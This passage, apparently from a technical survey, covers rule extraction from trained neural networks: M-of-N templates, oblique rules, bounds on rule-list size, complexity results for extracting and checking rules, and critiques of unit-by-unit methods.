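On 14 artificial training sets, almost every run that covered all the examples recovered exactly the rules that had generated them, and the few others found equivalent rules. In a comparison on four rule sets, with about 5% of the possible strings used for training, RuleNet transformed every test string correctly, while an ordinary network with one hidden layer got between 7% and 35% right.

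These tasks suited RuleNet perfectly, since McMillan and colleagues had generated the examples from rules of the form that its templates can express. They also tried it on English sentences, where it had to decide what part each noun plays in the action. One of the six rules it learned identifies "fork" as the instrument in "The boy ate the pasta with the fork", because the object is a thing and the noun after "with" is a utensil. The rules covered 97% of the 152 training sentences and gave the right answer on 84% of 1,307 others. Włodzisław Duch argues in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that RuleNet is not a general technique, since it needs discrete features and a special architecture for converting strings.

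### Templates for M-of-N rules

Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994) applied the idea to ordinary networks after training. Its templates covered M-of-N rules of any length, with or without negated conditions, while McMillan's had allowed at most two conditions and no negations.

They code a yes as +1 and a no as −1, instead of 1 and 0. The template for "at least M of N conditions" is then:

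- a weight of p for each condition that requires a yes, and −p for each that requires a no;
- a weight of 0 for every other input;
- a threshold term of (1 + N − 2M) · p.

To see why this works, suppose c of the N conditions are true. They add c · p to the total, and the N − c false ones subtract (N − c) · p. With the threshold term, the total is

(2(c − M) + 1) · p.

This is p if exactly M conditions hold and −p if one fewer holds, so the unit switches at the right point.

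With inputs of 0 and 1, the template has the same weights but a threshold term of (½ + q − M) · p, where q is the number of negated conditions. Blasig's permitted values follow this template with p fixed at 6, and the weights that KBANN derives from a rule follow it with p = 4. Both methods impose a template on the weights before or during training, whereas Alexander and Mozer train the network without this constraint and look for the nearest template afterwards.

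The scale p has to fit the unit, because doubling all its weights and its threshold term doesn't change the point at which it switches. For a given template, Alexander and Mozer choose the p that minimises the squared distance between the template t and the actual weights w, counting the threshold term as one more weight:

d² = Σ (tᵢ − wᵢ)².

Setting the slope of d² with respect to p to zero gives

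p* = (Σ |wᵢ| + (1 + N − 2M) · b) / (N + (1 + N − 2M)²),

where b is the unit's threshold term and the sum runs over the N inputs in the rule. The program computes p* and the distance for each candidate template and takes the rule with the smallest distance.

Craven's unit shows how the calculation goes. In the new coding, its weights are 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2, and its threshold term is −4. (Each weight is halved, and half the sum of the old weights is added to the old threshold term.) For "at least 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅}", the formula gives

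p* = (3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4) / (4 + 1) = 2.6.

The template's weights are therefore 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 0 and −2.6, with a threshold term of −2.6. The squared distance is 3.2, the sum of 0.16 for x₁, 0.36 for each of the other three conditions and 1.96 for the threshold term.

The extraction error and p* give a rough check on the result. The extraction error is the squared distance as a percentage of the sum of the squared weights, and is 8.6% in this example. The template's total is never closer to zero than p*, so a large p* means that the unit is clearly on or off. If p* were 0.5, a hyperbolic tangent unit could give an output of only 0.46, and the rules for later units, which assume inputs near −1 or 1, would be unreliable.

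### Why sorting the weights is enough

There are 393,660 possible M-of-N rules over ten inputs and more than 46 billion over twenty. Two observations let Alexander and Mozer test only 30 rules for ten inputs and 110 for twenty, and these are guaranteed to include the rule nearest to the weights.

For a given M and N, the template has N weights of size p and zeros elsewhere, so only the positions and signs of those N weights remain to be chosen. Placing a p where the actual weight is larger in absolute value reduces the squared distance more, so the best positions are those of the N largest weights in absolute value. Each p should take the sign of the weight it replaces. Sorting the weights once by absolute value therefore determines which conditions go into the rule and leaves one template for each pair of M and N. With ten inputs there are 55 such pairs.

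For a fixed N, the templates "at least M" and "at least N + 1 − M" have identical weights and opposite threshold terms. For example, 2-of-10 has a threshold term of 7p and 9-of-10 has −7p. If the unit's own threshold term is negative, 9-of-10 is closer whatever the value of p, and the program can skip 2-of-10. With ten inputs, this removes 25 of the 55 pairs of M and N and leaves 30, including five whose threshold term is zero, such as 2-of-3. For an even number of inputs n, n(n + 2)/4 templates remain, which gives 110 for twenty inputs. The number of templates therefore grows with the square of n instead of exponentially.

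This argument depends on how the inputs are coded. With inputs of 0 and 1, the template's threshold term varies with the number of negated conditions. Swapping a positive weight for a negative one therefore also changes the threshold term, so the largest weights are not always the best choice, and the program would have to generate many more templates.

### Nested rules, and a near miss

A simple M-of-N rule treats all its conditions alike, so it cannot describe Craven's unit, where x₁ is indispensable and the other conditions are not. Alexander and Mozer therefore added two nested forms, which they call augmented expressions:

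- an M-of-N rule holds, and so do all of some further conditions;
- an M-of-N rule holds, or at least one of some further conditions does.

A single unit can compute either form. Including both forms raises the number of templates to 150 for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty, and the number grows with the cube of n.

For Craven's unit, suitable weights are 2p for x₁, p for x₂ and x₃, 0 for x₄ and −p for x₅, with a threshold term of −2p. The table compares this nested rule with the closest simple M-of-N rules. The last column counts the disagreements over all 32 possible cases.

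| Rule | Best p | Squared distance | Cases where the rule and the unit differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅} | 1.82 | 0.64 | 0 |
| All 4 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅} | 1.62 | 3.08 | 6 |
| At least 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃, not x₅} | 2.60 | 3.20 | 2 |
| All 3 of {x₁, x₂, x₃} | 2.14 | 4.86 | 4 |

The nearest template is exactly right when nested rules are available, but with only simple rules, the nearest one makes three times as many errors as the second nearest. A small distance between weights doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, because the distance counts every difference equally, while the output depends only on which side of zero the total falls. Running the closest few rules on some cases would catch this mistake, but Alexander and Mozer's procedure uses only the weights. This makes it fast and means it needs no training data, whereas Towell and Shavlik's MofN depends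 heavily on its training examples.

### What the templates found

On four small logic problems, the extracted rules classified every possible input correctly, and the average extraction error never exceeded 2.2%. One of these problems was "exclusive or" (exactly one of two inputs is yes), learned by a network with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. The hidden unit can detect that both inputs are yes, and the output unit has to compute "at least one input is yes, and the hidden unit is off". This rule is nested, so simple M-of-N templates would have failed even on a network this small.

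On the three MONK's problems, the rules were as accurate as the networks, scoring 100% on the first two and 97.2% on the third, which has deliberate errors in its training data. Since the tests covered all 432 possible robots, the rules for the first two problems agreed with the networks on every one. Many of Towell and Shavlik's networks had failed on the second problem, where exactly two of six conditions must hold, because they started from damaged rules. Alexander and Mozer's network started from random weights. One of its hidden units learned to detect "at least 2 of the six" and the other "at least 3", and the output unit required the first to be on and the second off.

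They also tested the method on three sets of real data. The figures are averages on cases held back from training.

| Task | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters in DNA | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Party of a member of Congress, from 16 votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The promoter network had no hidden units, and one rule describes all of it: a sequence is a promoter if it matches at least 5 of 13 letters at fixed positions. Expressing this as conjunctive rules would take 1,287 of them. But replacing the network with the single rule lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points. Alexander and Mozer acknowledge that Towell and Shavlik's rules were more accurate, at 93% to 96%. They argue that rules full of numerical coefficients may give too much detail for someone who wants the nearest symbolic interpretation, and that each method is useful for some purposes.

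For the voting data, the most common rule was nested. It classifies a member as a Democrat if at least five of six listed votes went a certain way, or if the vote on freezing physicians' fees did. The rules and the network were almost equally accurate, and Alexander and Mozer took this as a sign that the rules capture much of what the network computes. But the two could still have disagreed on as many as 8.4% of cases, since the network was wrong on 4.3% and the rules on 4.1%, and these may have been different cases.

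Only the breast cancer network had hidden units, three of them. In a typical result, the rules did not use one of the three. The network predicts a malignant tumour if at least four measurements exceed their limits in the first list and at least three exceed their limits in the second:

| Measurement | Limit in the first list | Limit in the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Thickness | 3 | 6 |
| Size | 1 | 1 |
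| Shape | – | 1 |
| Adhesion | 1 | – |
| Epithelial | 5 | 1 |
| Nuclei | 3 | 8 |
| Chromatin | 1 | – |
| Normal | 2 | 9 |
| Mitoses | 1 | – |

This description is compact. There are 70 ways to satisfy the first condition with exactly four items and 20 ways to satisfy the second with exactly three, so a list of conjunctions would start from 1,400 combinations, although many overlap. A doctor could apply the two lists by counting, but their meaning is less clear because they share several measurements with different limits and neither is an obvious medical concept. Alexander and Mozer also made this network easier to translate by allowing only positive weights into its hidden units and briefly retraining the output unit after extracting the hidden units' rules.

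### Conditions that are weighted sums

M-of-N rules still test one feature at a time, which suits yes/no inputs better than measurements. Suppose a case belongs to a class if two measurements, each between 0 and 100, add up to at most 100. On a graph of the two measurements, the boundary is a slanted line. Rules such as "the first is at most 20 and the second at most 80" each cover a rectangle, so a list of them can only approximate the line with a staircase. If the cases are spread evenly and the rules must not include any case from outside the class, nine rules miss at least a tenth of the class, and reducing that to a hundredth takes 99 rules.

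Oblique rules, the kind that Setiono and Liu extract with NeuroLinear, avoid the staircase because their conditions are weighted sums:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ < η.

The class above then needs a single rule, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100.

Like NeuroRule, NeuroLinear groups the outputs of each hidden unit after pruning, but it chooses the groups by their relation to the classes. At first, every distinct output value is an interval of its own. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, the program calculates

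χ² = Σ (A − E)² / E,

where A is the number of cases of one class in one interval and E is the number one would expect if the classes were mixed in the same proportions in both. If one interval holds 8 sick and 2 healthy patients and the next holds 7 and 3, χ² is about 0.27. If the next holds 2 and 8, it is 7.2. The program merges the pair with the lowest value and repeats this with a gradually rising limit. It does not allow a merger that would leave patients from different classes with the same combination of intervals.

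In the heart-disease network described earlier, the second hidden unit had three output intervals, divided at 0.05 and 0.47. Inverting the hyperbolic tangent turns these into limits of 0.05 and 0.51 on the unit's total. "The total is at least 0.51" is already an oblique condition on the inputs, so NeuroLinear does not have to search for the combinations of inputs that produce each value, as NeuroRule did. That search grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a hidden unit.

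The rules can still differ from the network. The network's boundary between classes may be curved, while the boundary of the rules consists of straight pieces. Setiono and Liu describe the fidelity as high but give no figures for it. They do compare the rules with those from C4.5 on five data sets:

| Data | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, NeuroLinear | Rules, C4.5 | Rules, NeuroLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
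| Credit approval | 84.2% | 83.6% | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Boston housing | 83.8% | 80.6% | 15.2 | 3.1 |
| Heart disease | 75.5% | 78.2% | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Breast cancer | 95.3% | 95.7% | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Sonar | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7 | 7.0 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but all the differences in the number of rules are. On the housing data, NeuroLinear needed about a fifth as many rules.

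The number of rules understates the complexity of NeuroLinear's results, though. Each C4.5 condition compares one attribute with one limit, while an oblique condition can contain a coefficient for every input left after pruning. The sonar data have 60 measurements, so seven such rules could contain far more numbers than C4.5's ten. A fairer comparison would have used decision trees that also split on weighted sums. Such trees existed, but Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* notes that nobody had yet compared them with neural methods of this kind. It also reports the same trade-off among decision trees, where those with oblique splits are smaller and, for some data, significantly more accurate, but have rules that are harder to understand.

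### How much a rule should be able to express

An oblique rule for Craven's unit is as short as the nested one:

if 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9, then the output is 1.

The inequality is exact and takes no work to find, because it is the unit itself with the threshold term moved to the other side. But a reader has to work out from the coefficients whether the unit can be on without x₁. The nested rule shows this at a glance. The three conjunctive rules show it too, and each can be read on its own, but for a larger unit the list would soon be too long to read.

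In general, the more a rule language can express, the fewer rules a description needs, and the closer each rule comes to restating the weights. Duch and two colleagues describe the last step, in which the conditions of an M-of-N rule have different weights and can be true to a degree, making the rule equivalent to an ordinary unit. The three, who included NeuroLinear's builder, Setiono, warn that rules based on combinations of features are difficult to comprehend, a problem they call "mixing apples with oranges". NeuroLinear's main condition for heart disease had this problem because it added a blood pressure to a reading from an electrocardiogram and several yes/no answers.

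How acceptable this is depends on the features. A sum of two lengths or two debts is meaningful in itself, and an oblique rule about it may be clearer than a series of simple rules that approximate it in steps. M-of-N rules are easiest to accept where the conditions are interchangeable, as with the letters at which a protein can bond to DNA. Duch and colleagues recommend trying the simplest rules first and using more complex forms only if those fail.

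Setiono later took a middle course with Baesens and Mues in *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes* (2008). They extract rules that keep conditions on discrete attributes, such as a patient's sex, separate from conditions on continuous ones, such as blood pressure, so a rule can no longer add the two kinds of attribute together.

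## How many rules a sparse network can still need

How long it takes to find the rules is a separate problem from how many rules are needed. Suppose a unit has twenty equal positive weights. If it comes on only when all twenty inputs are yes, one conjunctive rule describes it, although the subset method would go through about a million combinations to find it. If it comes on when any ten inputs are yes, the correct list has 184,756 rules, and no search can shorten it.

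### The longest list for one unit

A negative weight on x works like a positive weight on "not x", so we can treat every weight as positive. Each maximally general rule is then a set of conditions, and no set contains another, since the larger one would be redundant. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that n conditions allow at most C(n, n/2) such sets (the middle binomial coefficient), with n/2 rounded down if n is odd.

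To see why, put the n conditions in a random order. The chance that the conditions of a given k-condition rule come before all the others is 1/C(n, k). This can't happen for two rules in the same order, because one would then contain the other. The chances for all the rules therefore add up to at most 1. Each chance is at least 1 divided by the middle binomial coefficient, so the number of rules can't exceed that coefficient.

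A unit with equal weights reaches this maximum if it comes on when at least half of its conditions hold:

| Inputs | Longest possible list of conjunctive rules | The same unit as an M-of-N rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | at least 3 of 5 |
| 11 | 462 | at least 6 of 11 |
| 21 | 352,716 | at least 11 of 21 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | at least 25 of 50 |

All of these conjunctive rules are needed. In the 3-of-5 unit, a rule that covers the case where only x₁, x₂ and x₃ are yes has to require all three. If it left out x₁, it would also cover the case where only x₂ and x₃ are yes, when the unit is off. For the same reason, each of the ten cases with exactly three yes answers needs its own rule.

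Each input that pruning removes roughly halves the longest possible list of rules. Going from 21 inputs to 11 shortens it by a factor of more than 700, and a unit with three inputs never needs more than three rules. M-of-N rules help most when a unit's weights are equal, which is also when lists of conjunctive rules are longest.

### Rules that are short and easy to find

A unit with unequal weights often needs fewer rules, and sometimes a program can find them almost directly. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, start with the feature that has the largest weight and make two comparisons:

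- If this weight alone reaches the threshold, the feature is enough to turn the unit on.
- If all the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the feature is indispensable.

In either case, the program records that part of the rule and moves on to the next feature. Suppose a unit has weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and comes on when the weights of the features present add up to at least 1. The program finds that x₁ and x₂ are both required, along with any one of the other four features, whereas a list of conjunctive rules would need four rules to say the same thing.

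If neither comparison succeeds, the program tests for an M-of-N rule, which is exact if the M smallest weights together reach the threshold and the M − 1 largest do not. If this test also fails, the program splits the problem in two, setting the feature with the largest weight to yes in one part and no in the other, and repeats the tests on each part. The work can double with each feature, so the worst case is still exponential.

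Craven's five-input unit needs only one split, on x₁. If x₁ is no, the unit is always off. If x₁ is yes, the program finds an M-of-N rule for the other features, which gives the nested rule that describes the unit exactly.

A single leftover weight can make the extracted rule much longer than necessary. Liu and colleagues give a unit with weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29. Any three of the first six features reach at least 30, while any two reach at most 24 even with the seventh, so the rule is "at least 3 of the first six". But the program tests for a majority among all seven features, finds none, and prints a formula that mentions features 34 times. Deleting the useless seventh connection first would have shortened the formula to one line.

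### Most units have no exact M-of-N rule

The table compares the number of different functions of n yes/no inputs that a single on/off unit can compute with the number of M-of-N rules, 2n · 3ⁿ⁻¹. The first count comes from *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Inputs | M-of-N rules | Functions a unit can compute | Share with an exact M-of-N rule |
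|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| 3 | 54 | 104 | 52% |
| 4 | 216 | 1,882 | 11% |
| 5 | 810 | 94,572 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 34,992 | about 1.76 × 10¹³ | about 1 in 500 million |

With two inputs, the only functions missing are "always on" and "always off". With three, the nested rules that Alexander and Mozer added, such as "x₁ and at least one of {x₂, x₃}", supply everything else. With four inputs, they no longer do. A unit with the total

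2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2.5

comes on if x₁ and any one of the others hold, or if all three others hold. No feature is indispensable and none is enough alone, so neither nested form fits. One could write "at least 3 of {x₁, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄}", counting x₁ twice, but that amounts to giving x₁ its weight of 2 again.

The gap between the number of functions a unit can compute and the number of simple rules widens as inputs are added. Liu and colleagues cite a result that a unit with n inputs can compute at least 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 functions. For 50 inputs this is 2¹²²⁵, but there are fewer than 2⁸⁵ M-of-N rules. Even the rules that can be found with the two comparisons above, which join one feature at a time by "and" or "or", number fewer than 2³³¹.

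These figures count every function once, but training doesn't produce them all equally often. Blasig's penalty, for instance, produces only units with an exact M-of-N rule. An inexact rule may also be close enough, as when rounding the weights of Craven's unit changed its output in two of 32 cases. But an ordinary trained unit may not have an exact M-of-N description.

### A sparse network with half a million rules

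Limiting the fan-in of every unit limits the rules for each unit, but not the rules for the network. Parity, which asks whether the number of yes answers is odd, is the standard example. For two inputs a and b, it means that exactly one of them is yes, and three small units can compute it:

- u is on if a + b − 0.5 > 0, meaning that at least one input is yes;
- v is on if a + b − 1.5 > 0, meaning that both are;
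- the output is on if u − v − 0.5 > 0, meaning that u is on and v is off.

Each unit has two incoming weights, each 1 or −1. To handle more inputs, we can feed the output of one such block into the next, together with a new input. Twenty inputs take 19 blocks, with 57 units and 114 weights. This is about as sparse as a network that uses twenty inputs can be, and no penalty or pruning method could make the weights simpler.

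Yet a list of conjunctive rules that goes directly from the inputs to the output needs 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rules. Changing any one input changes the output, so a rule that leaves out an input covers cases with both outputs and is wrong for some of them. Each rule must therefore include all twenty inputs and covers only one case. The list needs one rule for each case with an odd number of yes inputs, which is half of the 2²⁰ cases.

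A layered description is much shorter. Each block needs two rules, one saying that its output is on if a is yes and b is no, and the other that it is on if b is yes and a is no. The whole network therefore needs 38 rules with two conditions each. In this network, a reader can also interpret each block's output, which is on when the number of yes answers so far is odd. Without such meanings, the 38 rules would only restate how the units are connected. Whether the units of a trained network have readable meanings is a separate question.

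M-of-N rules give another layered description, with fewer steps. The number of yes answers is odd if it is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4, and so on up to at least 19 but not at least 20. This takes twenty M-of-N conditions, all over the same twenty features. A network built this way needs hidden units with twenty inputs each, so here the network with more connections is easier to describe.

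Layered descriptions can also be longer than necessary. Craven observes that the rule sets from unit-by-unit methods tend to grow with the size of the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated. For example, two hidden units that compute the same thing produce two sets of rules.

### Simple units, hard questions

Researchers have also proved that finding or checking rules is hard in general. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. This would follow if the classes P and NP differ, which nobody has proved.

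The early result in this field comes from Golea's 1996 workshop paper on the complexity of rule extraction and network querying. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, summarises it as showing that, in many cases, extracting rules is NP-hard, both from a trained network and directly from the data. If so, learning rules directly from the examples doesn't avoid the difficulty. The NP-hardness result doesn't assume that P and NP are different, but the conclusion that no fast method exists does.

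Liu and colleagues later proved that deciding whether a network ever outputs 1 is NP-hard, even when each hidden unit has only three non-zero weights, each 1 or −1. They start from 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether any case meets every demand in a list. Each demand has the form "at least one of these three conditions must hold", such as "x₁ or not x₃ or x₄". They turn each demand into a hidden unit, and the output unit comes on only if every hidden unit is on. Deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 is then the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

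One can read an exact M-of-N rule for every unit in this network straight from its weights. The rule is "at least 1 of 3" for each hidden unit and "all" for the output unit. (The output unit has many inputs, but a tree of two-input "and" units could replace it.) Describing the network layer by layer is therefore easy, but combining the rules into a statement about the inputs is hard. If no case meets all the conditions, the complete list of rules for output 1 is empty, and finding even this shortest possible answer may take very long.

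Reducing the number of hidden units is not enough either. A second proof by Liu and colleagues uses only two hidden units, which share the same large whole-number weights but have slightly different thresholds. Suppose the weights are 7, 12, 19 and 30. The first unit turns on when the weights of the yes inputs add up to at least 37, and the second when they add up to at least 38. If the output is on only when the first unit is on and the second is off, it is on exactly when the weights add up to 37, as 7 and 30 do. With many inputs and weights of many digits, deciding whether any combination of inputs turns the output on is NP-hard.

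This proof needs weights whose length can grow with the number of inputs. If the weights are small whole numbers and there are only a few hidden units, the problem becomes manageable. Liu and colleagues go through the inputs one at a time and keep a table of how likely the remaining inputs are to reach each possible remaining threshold. With 50 inputs, two hidden units and thresholds of at most 25, the table has about 50 × 25 × 25 = 31,250 entries, compared with about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of inputs. Each additional hidden unit multiplies the size of the table by that unit's threshold. Penalties that leave a few small weight values are therefore most useful when they also leave very few hidden units.

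Checking a proposed rule is also hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for conjunctive, M-of-N and oblique rules. One counterexample disproves a wrong rule, but if P and NP differ, no fast method can confirm every correct one. The result covers networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and networks of on/off units with weights of −1, 0 and 1.

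The proof for ReLU networks needs only the simple rule that if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1. The proof for on/off networks is less informative about rule extraction, because it allows the rule's condition to be any logical formula, and all the difficulty comes from that formula. With the 3-SAT network, however, the difficulty comes from the network itself, since even the rule "the output is always 0" is hard to check.

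This explains a limitation of Gallant's interval test, which is fast and accepts only valid rules but misses some valid ones. If P and NP differ, every fast test that never accepts a wrong rule must miss some correct ones. In 1995, Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis computed tighter intervals by also working backwards from the output. According to Craven, it could still fail to confirm maximally general rules, because it too treated the hidden units in a layer as independent.

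Explaining a single prediction can be just as hard. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) considers the smallest set of a case's yes answers that would still give a positive prediction if all the other answers were no. Finding this set is NP-hard for networks with yes/no inputs and for binarized networks, whose weights take only two values. The proof uses a classifier that gives a positive prediction if a given formula holds or if all the answers are yes. When all of a case's answers are yes, a smaller set of them is enough for a positive prediction exactly when the formula has a solution.

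### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

A hardness proof needs only one family of difficult networks, which training may never produce. Few real classifications depend on whether a count is odd, and nobody trains a network to encode a 3-SAT problem. Liu and colleagues tested their program on networks with three architectures and found short rules. In one experiment, the program recovered the correct rule of a cell-division model from all three networks, although the rule's five features were mixed with ten irrelevant ones.

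The three networks also agreed on real data. For 232 members of Congress, the program classified a member as a Democrat if the member

- voted against freezing physicians' fees; or
- voted for the budget resolution, against the ban on anti-satellite tests and for cutting the synthetic fuels corporation.

This was right for 98.3% of members. For 5,644 mushrooms, it predicted "edible" if the spore print was not green and the smell was almond, anise or absent, and was right for 99.7% of them. These figures measure accuracy on the training records, not fidelity to the network. The program also ignored combinations of more than three conditions, which helped keep the rules short.

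The length of the rules depended on when training stopped. On the mushroom data, one network gave the same short rule at an error of 0.0228, even when the program allowed combinations of six conditions, and at 0.00258. By an error of 0.00086, the network had hardly any mistakes left to correct, but the rule had become several times longer, with more than 20 conditions, although the program allowed combinations of only three. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting.

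Other trained networks, such as Saito and Nakano's, had produced long lists of rules from the start. Craven cites four groups of experiments and concludes that conjunctive descriptions of networks are "often very large and incomprehensible". A trained network can therefore need far more rules than anyone wants to read, even if the number is well below the theoretical maximum.

One way out is to accept a description that is sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues also extract rules with probabilities. Take a unit that comes on when

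2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ ≥ 2.

An exact conjunctive list for the unit has four rules. If each input is equally likely to be yes or no, two statements summarise the unit fairly well: it is on in 7 of 8 cases when x₂ is yes, and in 1 of 4 when x₂ is no. How informative such a summary is depends on the function. For parity, a rule that leaves out one feature is right in exactly half of the cases it covers, no better than chance.

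## Objections to reading rules unit by unit, and the turn to querying the whole network

By the mid-1990s, researchers could extract short rule lists from networks with few weights, clustered weights or weights close to a template. Craven reviewed these methods in 1996 and concluded that they "lack generality, scalability, or both". Generality is the range of networks a method applies to. Many methods needed a special training procedure, and others needed a particular architecture, S-shaped units or yes/no inputs. Scalability concerns how much longer extraction takes, and how much longer the rules become, as the network and the number of inputs grow.

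Methods were usually either fast or widely applicable, but not both. Alexander and Mozer's templates were fast even with many inputs, but they required yes/no inputs and hidden units that were individually meaningful. Thrun's validity interval analysis applied to almost any network, including those with continuous inputs, but it had no efficient way to search for rules and often made them too specific. Craven also found no method that let the user choose how much fidelity to give up for a shorter description.

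### Hidden units that are neither on nor off

Most unit-by-unit methods round each unit's output to 0 or 1, although hidden units often take values in between. Craven pointed out that the rounding can be wrong for output units too. A network with three classes normally predicts the class with the highest output. If the outputs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, it predicts the first class, but a method that rounds them treats all three as off and finds no rule that applies.

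One reply is to keep more than two levels, as NeuroRule did when it grouped a hidden unit's outputs into clusters. Another is to train the network so that the outputs fall into clear groups. Ishikawa and Blasig had done this by pushing each output towards its nearest limit. Huynh (2012), in *Extracting Symbolic Representations Learned by Neural Networks*, pushed the training cases away from each other instead, by adding this term to the training error:

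E₂ = −½ · Σ (hₖ(p) − hₖ(q))².

Here hₖ(p) is the output of hidden unit k on case p, and the sum runs over all hidden units and all pairs of cases p and q. Because of the minus sign, training lowers E₂ by increasing the distances. With 5,000 cases there are 25 million pairs, but the program doesn't have to go through them, because the slope of E₂ depends only on how far a unit's output on a case is from that unit's average output over all cases. If the average is 0.4, an output of 0.5 moves up and an output of 0.3 moves down.

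A later version uses the class labels to push apart only cases from different classes and pull together cases from the same class. Huynh extracted rules in the same way after each kind of training. The table gives the average number of rules over 100 runs, with their accuracy on new cases in brackets.

| Data | Ordinary training | All cases pushed apart | Classes pushed apart | C4.5 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
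| Waveforms | 70.1 (85.1%) | 14.3 (85.2%) | 8.8 (85.7%) | 77.5 (77.3%) |
| Yeast proteins | 90.2 (51.6%) | 51.4 (51.4%) | 52.5 (51.8%) | 36.5 (59.2%) |
| Image segments | 38.3 (91.6%) | 32.0 (89.3%) | 26.1 (91.9%) | 30.0 (95.7%) |
| Nursery school applications | 192.4 (88.6%) | 41.9 (89.3%) | 29.2 (89.9%) | 71.5 (91.3%) |
| Exon/intron boundaries | 90.2 (90.2%) | 78.7 (89.9%) | 26.9 (90.9%) | 39.9 (94.3%) |

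The class-aware version shortened every list considerably without making the rules less accurate. It also produced fewer rules than C4.5 on four of the five data sets, which Huynh counts as outperforming C4.5. However, C4.5 was more accurate on every data set except the waveform data. Huynh acknowledges that the numbers of rules for the waveform data are not comparable, because the conditions extracted from the network are weighted sums. The nine or so waveform rules use about 54 weights.

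Other details of the procedure also affect the number of rules. Huynh's earlier paper, *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation*, reported 18% to 53% fewer rules on four of these data sets, but the method failed on the image data, where accuracy dropped. In that paper, ordinary training led to 567 rules on the exon/intron data, compared with 90 in the dissertation. The new term cannot explain this difference, since ordinary training doesn't use it.

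The user also has to choose a weight for E₂. Huynh raised this weight in trial runs until accuracy fell by more than 5%, but a few runs in each experiment still produced very long lists.

### Hidden units without a meaning of their own

A rule for a hidden unit is useful to a reader only if the unit stands for something. Towell and Shavlik wrote that almost every extraction method assumes training does not significantly shift the meaning of units. This assumption was mostly true of their own networks, whose units took their names from the experts' rules. In an ordinary network, the units start with random weights, so they have no initial meaning for training to preserve.

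Craven added that trained networks often use many hidden units to represent a smaller number of features. Suppose a network must distinguish people under 40, people from 40 to 59, and people of 60 or over. One hidden unit might be on for the youngest and oldest groups, and another for everyone aged 40 or over. The two outputs together identify each age group, but the first unit's rule, "under 40 or at least 60", describes a group that people wouldn't normally treat as a category.

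The last step of extraction replaces the hidden units with conditions on the inputs, so readers don't need to know what the units mean if the combined rules are short. For parity, only the layered description is short enough to read, and understanding it requires knowing what the intermediate units mean.

Fewer weights make a hidden unit's rule shorter, but they don't make the unit meaningful. Gorban and his co-authors relied on a subject expert to interpret the units.

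### Rule lists that grow with the network

A larger network can lead to a longer rule list even if it computes nothing more complicated, because a unit-by-unit method writes at least one rule for every unit it keeps. Penalties and pruning can partly solve this by removing duplicate connections. But Craven noted that very large networks sometimes predict best, so shrinking one chosen for its accuracy may make it less accurate. Lu and colleagues lost some accuracy when they pruned their network.

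A related objection applies to every kind of rule extraction, because no method can describe a complicated function both briefly and exactly. The user therefore needs to be able to choose between a short, approximate description and a long, faithful one. Setting a minimum accuracy for pruning gives some control over this, but only indirectly, because it limits how many mistakes the pruned network makes, not how often it differs from the original.

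### Explaining a different network

Penalties, pruning with retraining, and networks built from rules all change what the network learns. Training data usually fit many different functions, and each training method tends to favour some of them, a tendency Craven calls the method's inductive bias. If ordinary backpropagation has the best bias for a particular problem, but we use a special training method because its networks are easier to read, we have, in his words, "really dodged the issue" of how to understand the better network.

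Suppose a bank uses a network that is right in 90% of cases, and a researcher trains a second network, with a penalty on the weights, that is also right in 90% of cases. Rules that match the second network perfectly could still disagree with the bank's network in up to 20% of cases, because the two networks may make their mistakes on different customers. The rules therefore might not correctly explain why the bank refused an applicant a loan.

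Craven accepted that Setiono and Liu had used the approach behind NeuroRule to extract concise rule sets from networks with few hidden units. But he thought its main limitation was a lack of generality, since "it makes so many assumptions about the network and how it was trained". He also noted that the search for a unit's rules starts from training examples and may therefore miss some of the rules.

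This objection is the most specific to sparse-weight methods. It doesn't apply to Alexander and Mozer's templates, which work on a network after ordinary training. It also matters little if the user has no existing network and only wants good rules about the data.

### Building a readable network from the start

If special training is acceptable, it can even produce a network so simple that it needs no extraction. Craven himself did this with Jeffrey Jackson in a method called BBP (boosting-based perceptron). It builds a single unit by adding inputs one at a time, each of them an individual feature or a pair of features.

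At each step, the program scores how well every feature and every pair of features agrees with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It halves each pair's score, so a pair has to be twice as good as a single feature to be chosen. For example, a pair with a score of 0.5 counts as 0.25 and ranks below a single feature with a score of 0.3.

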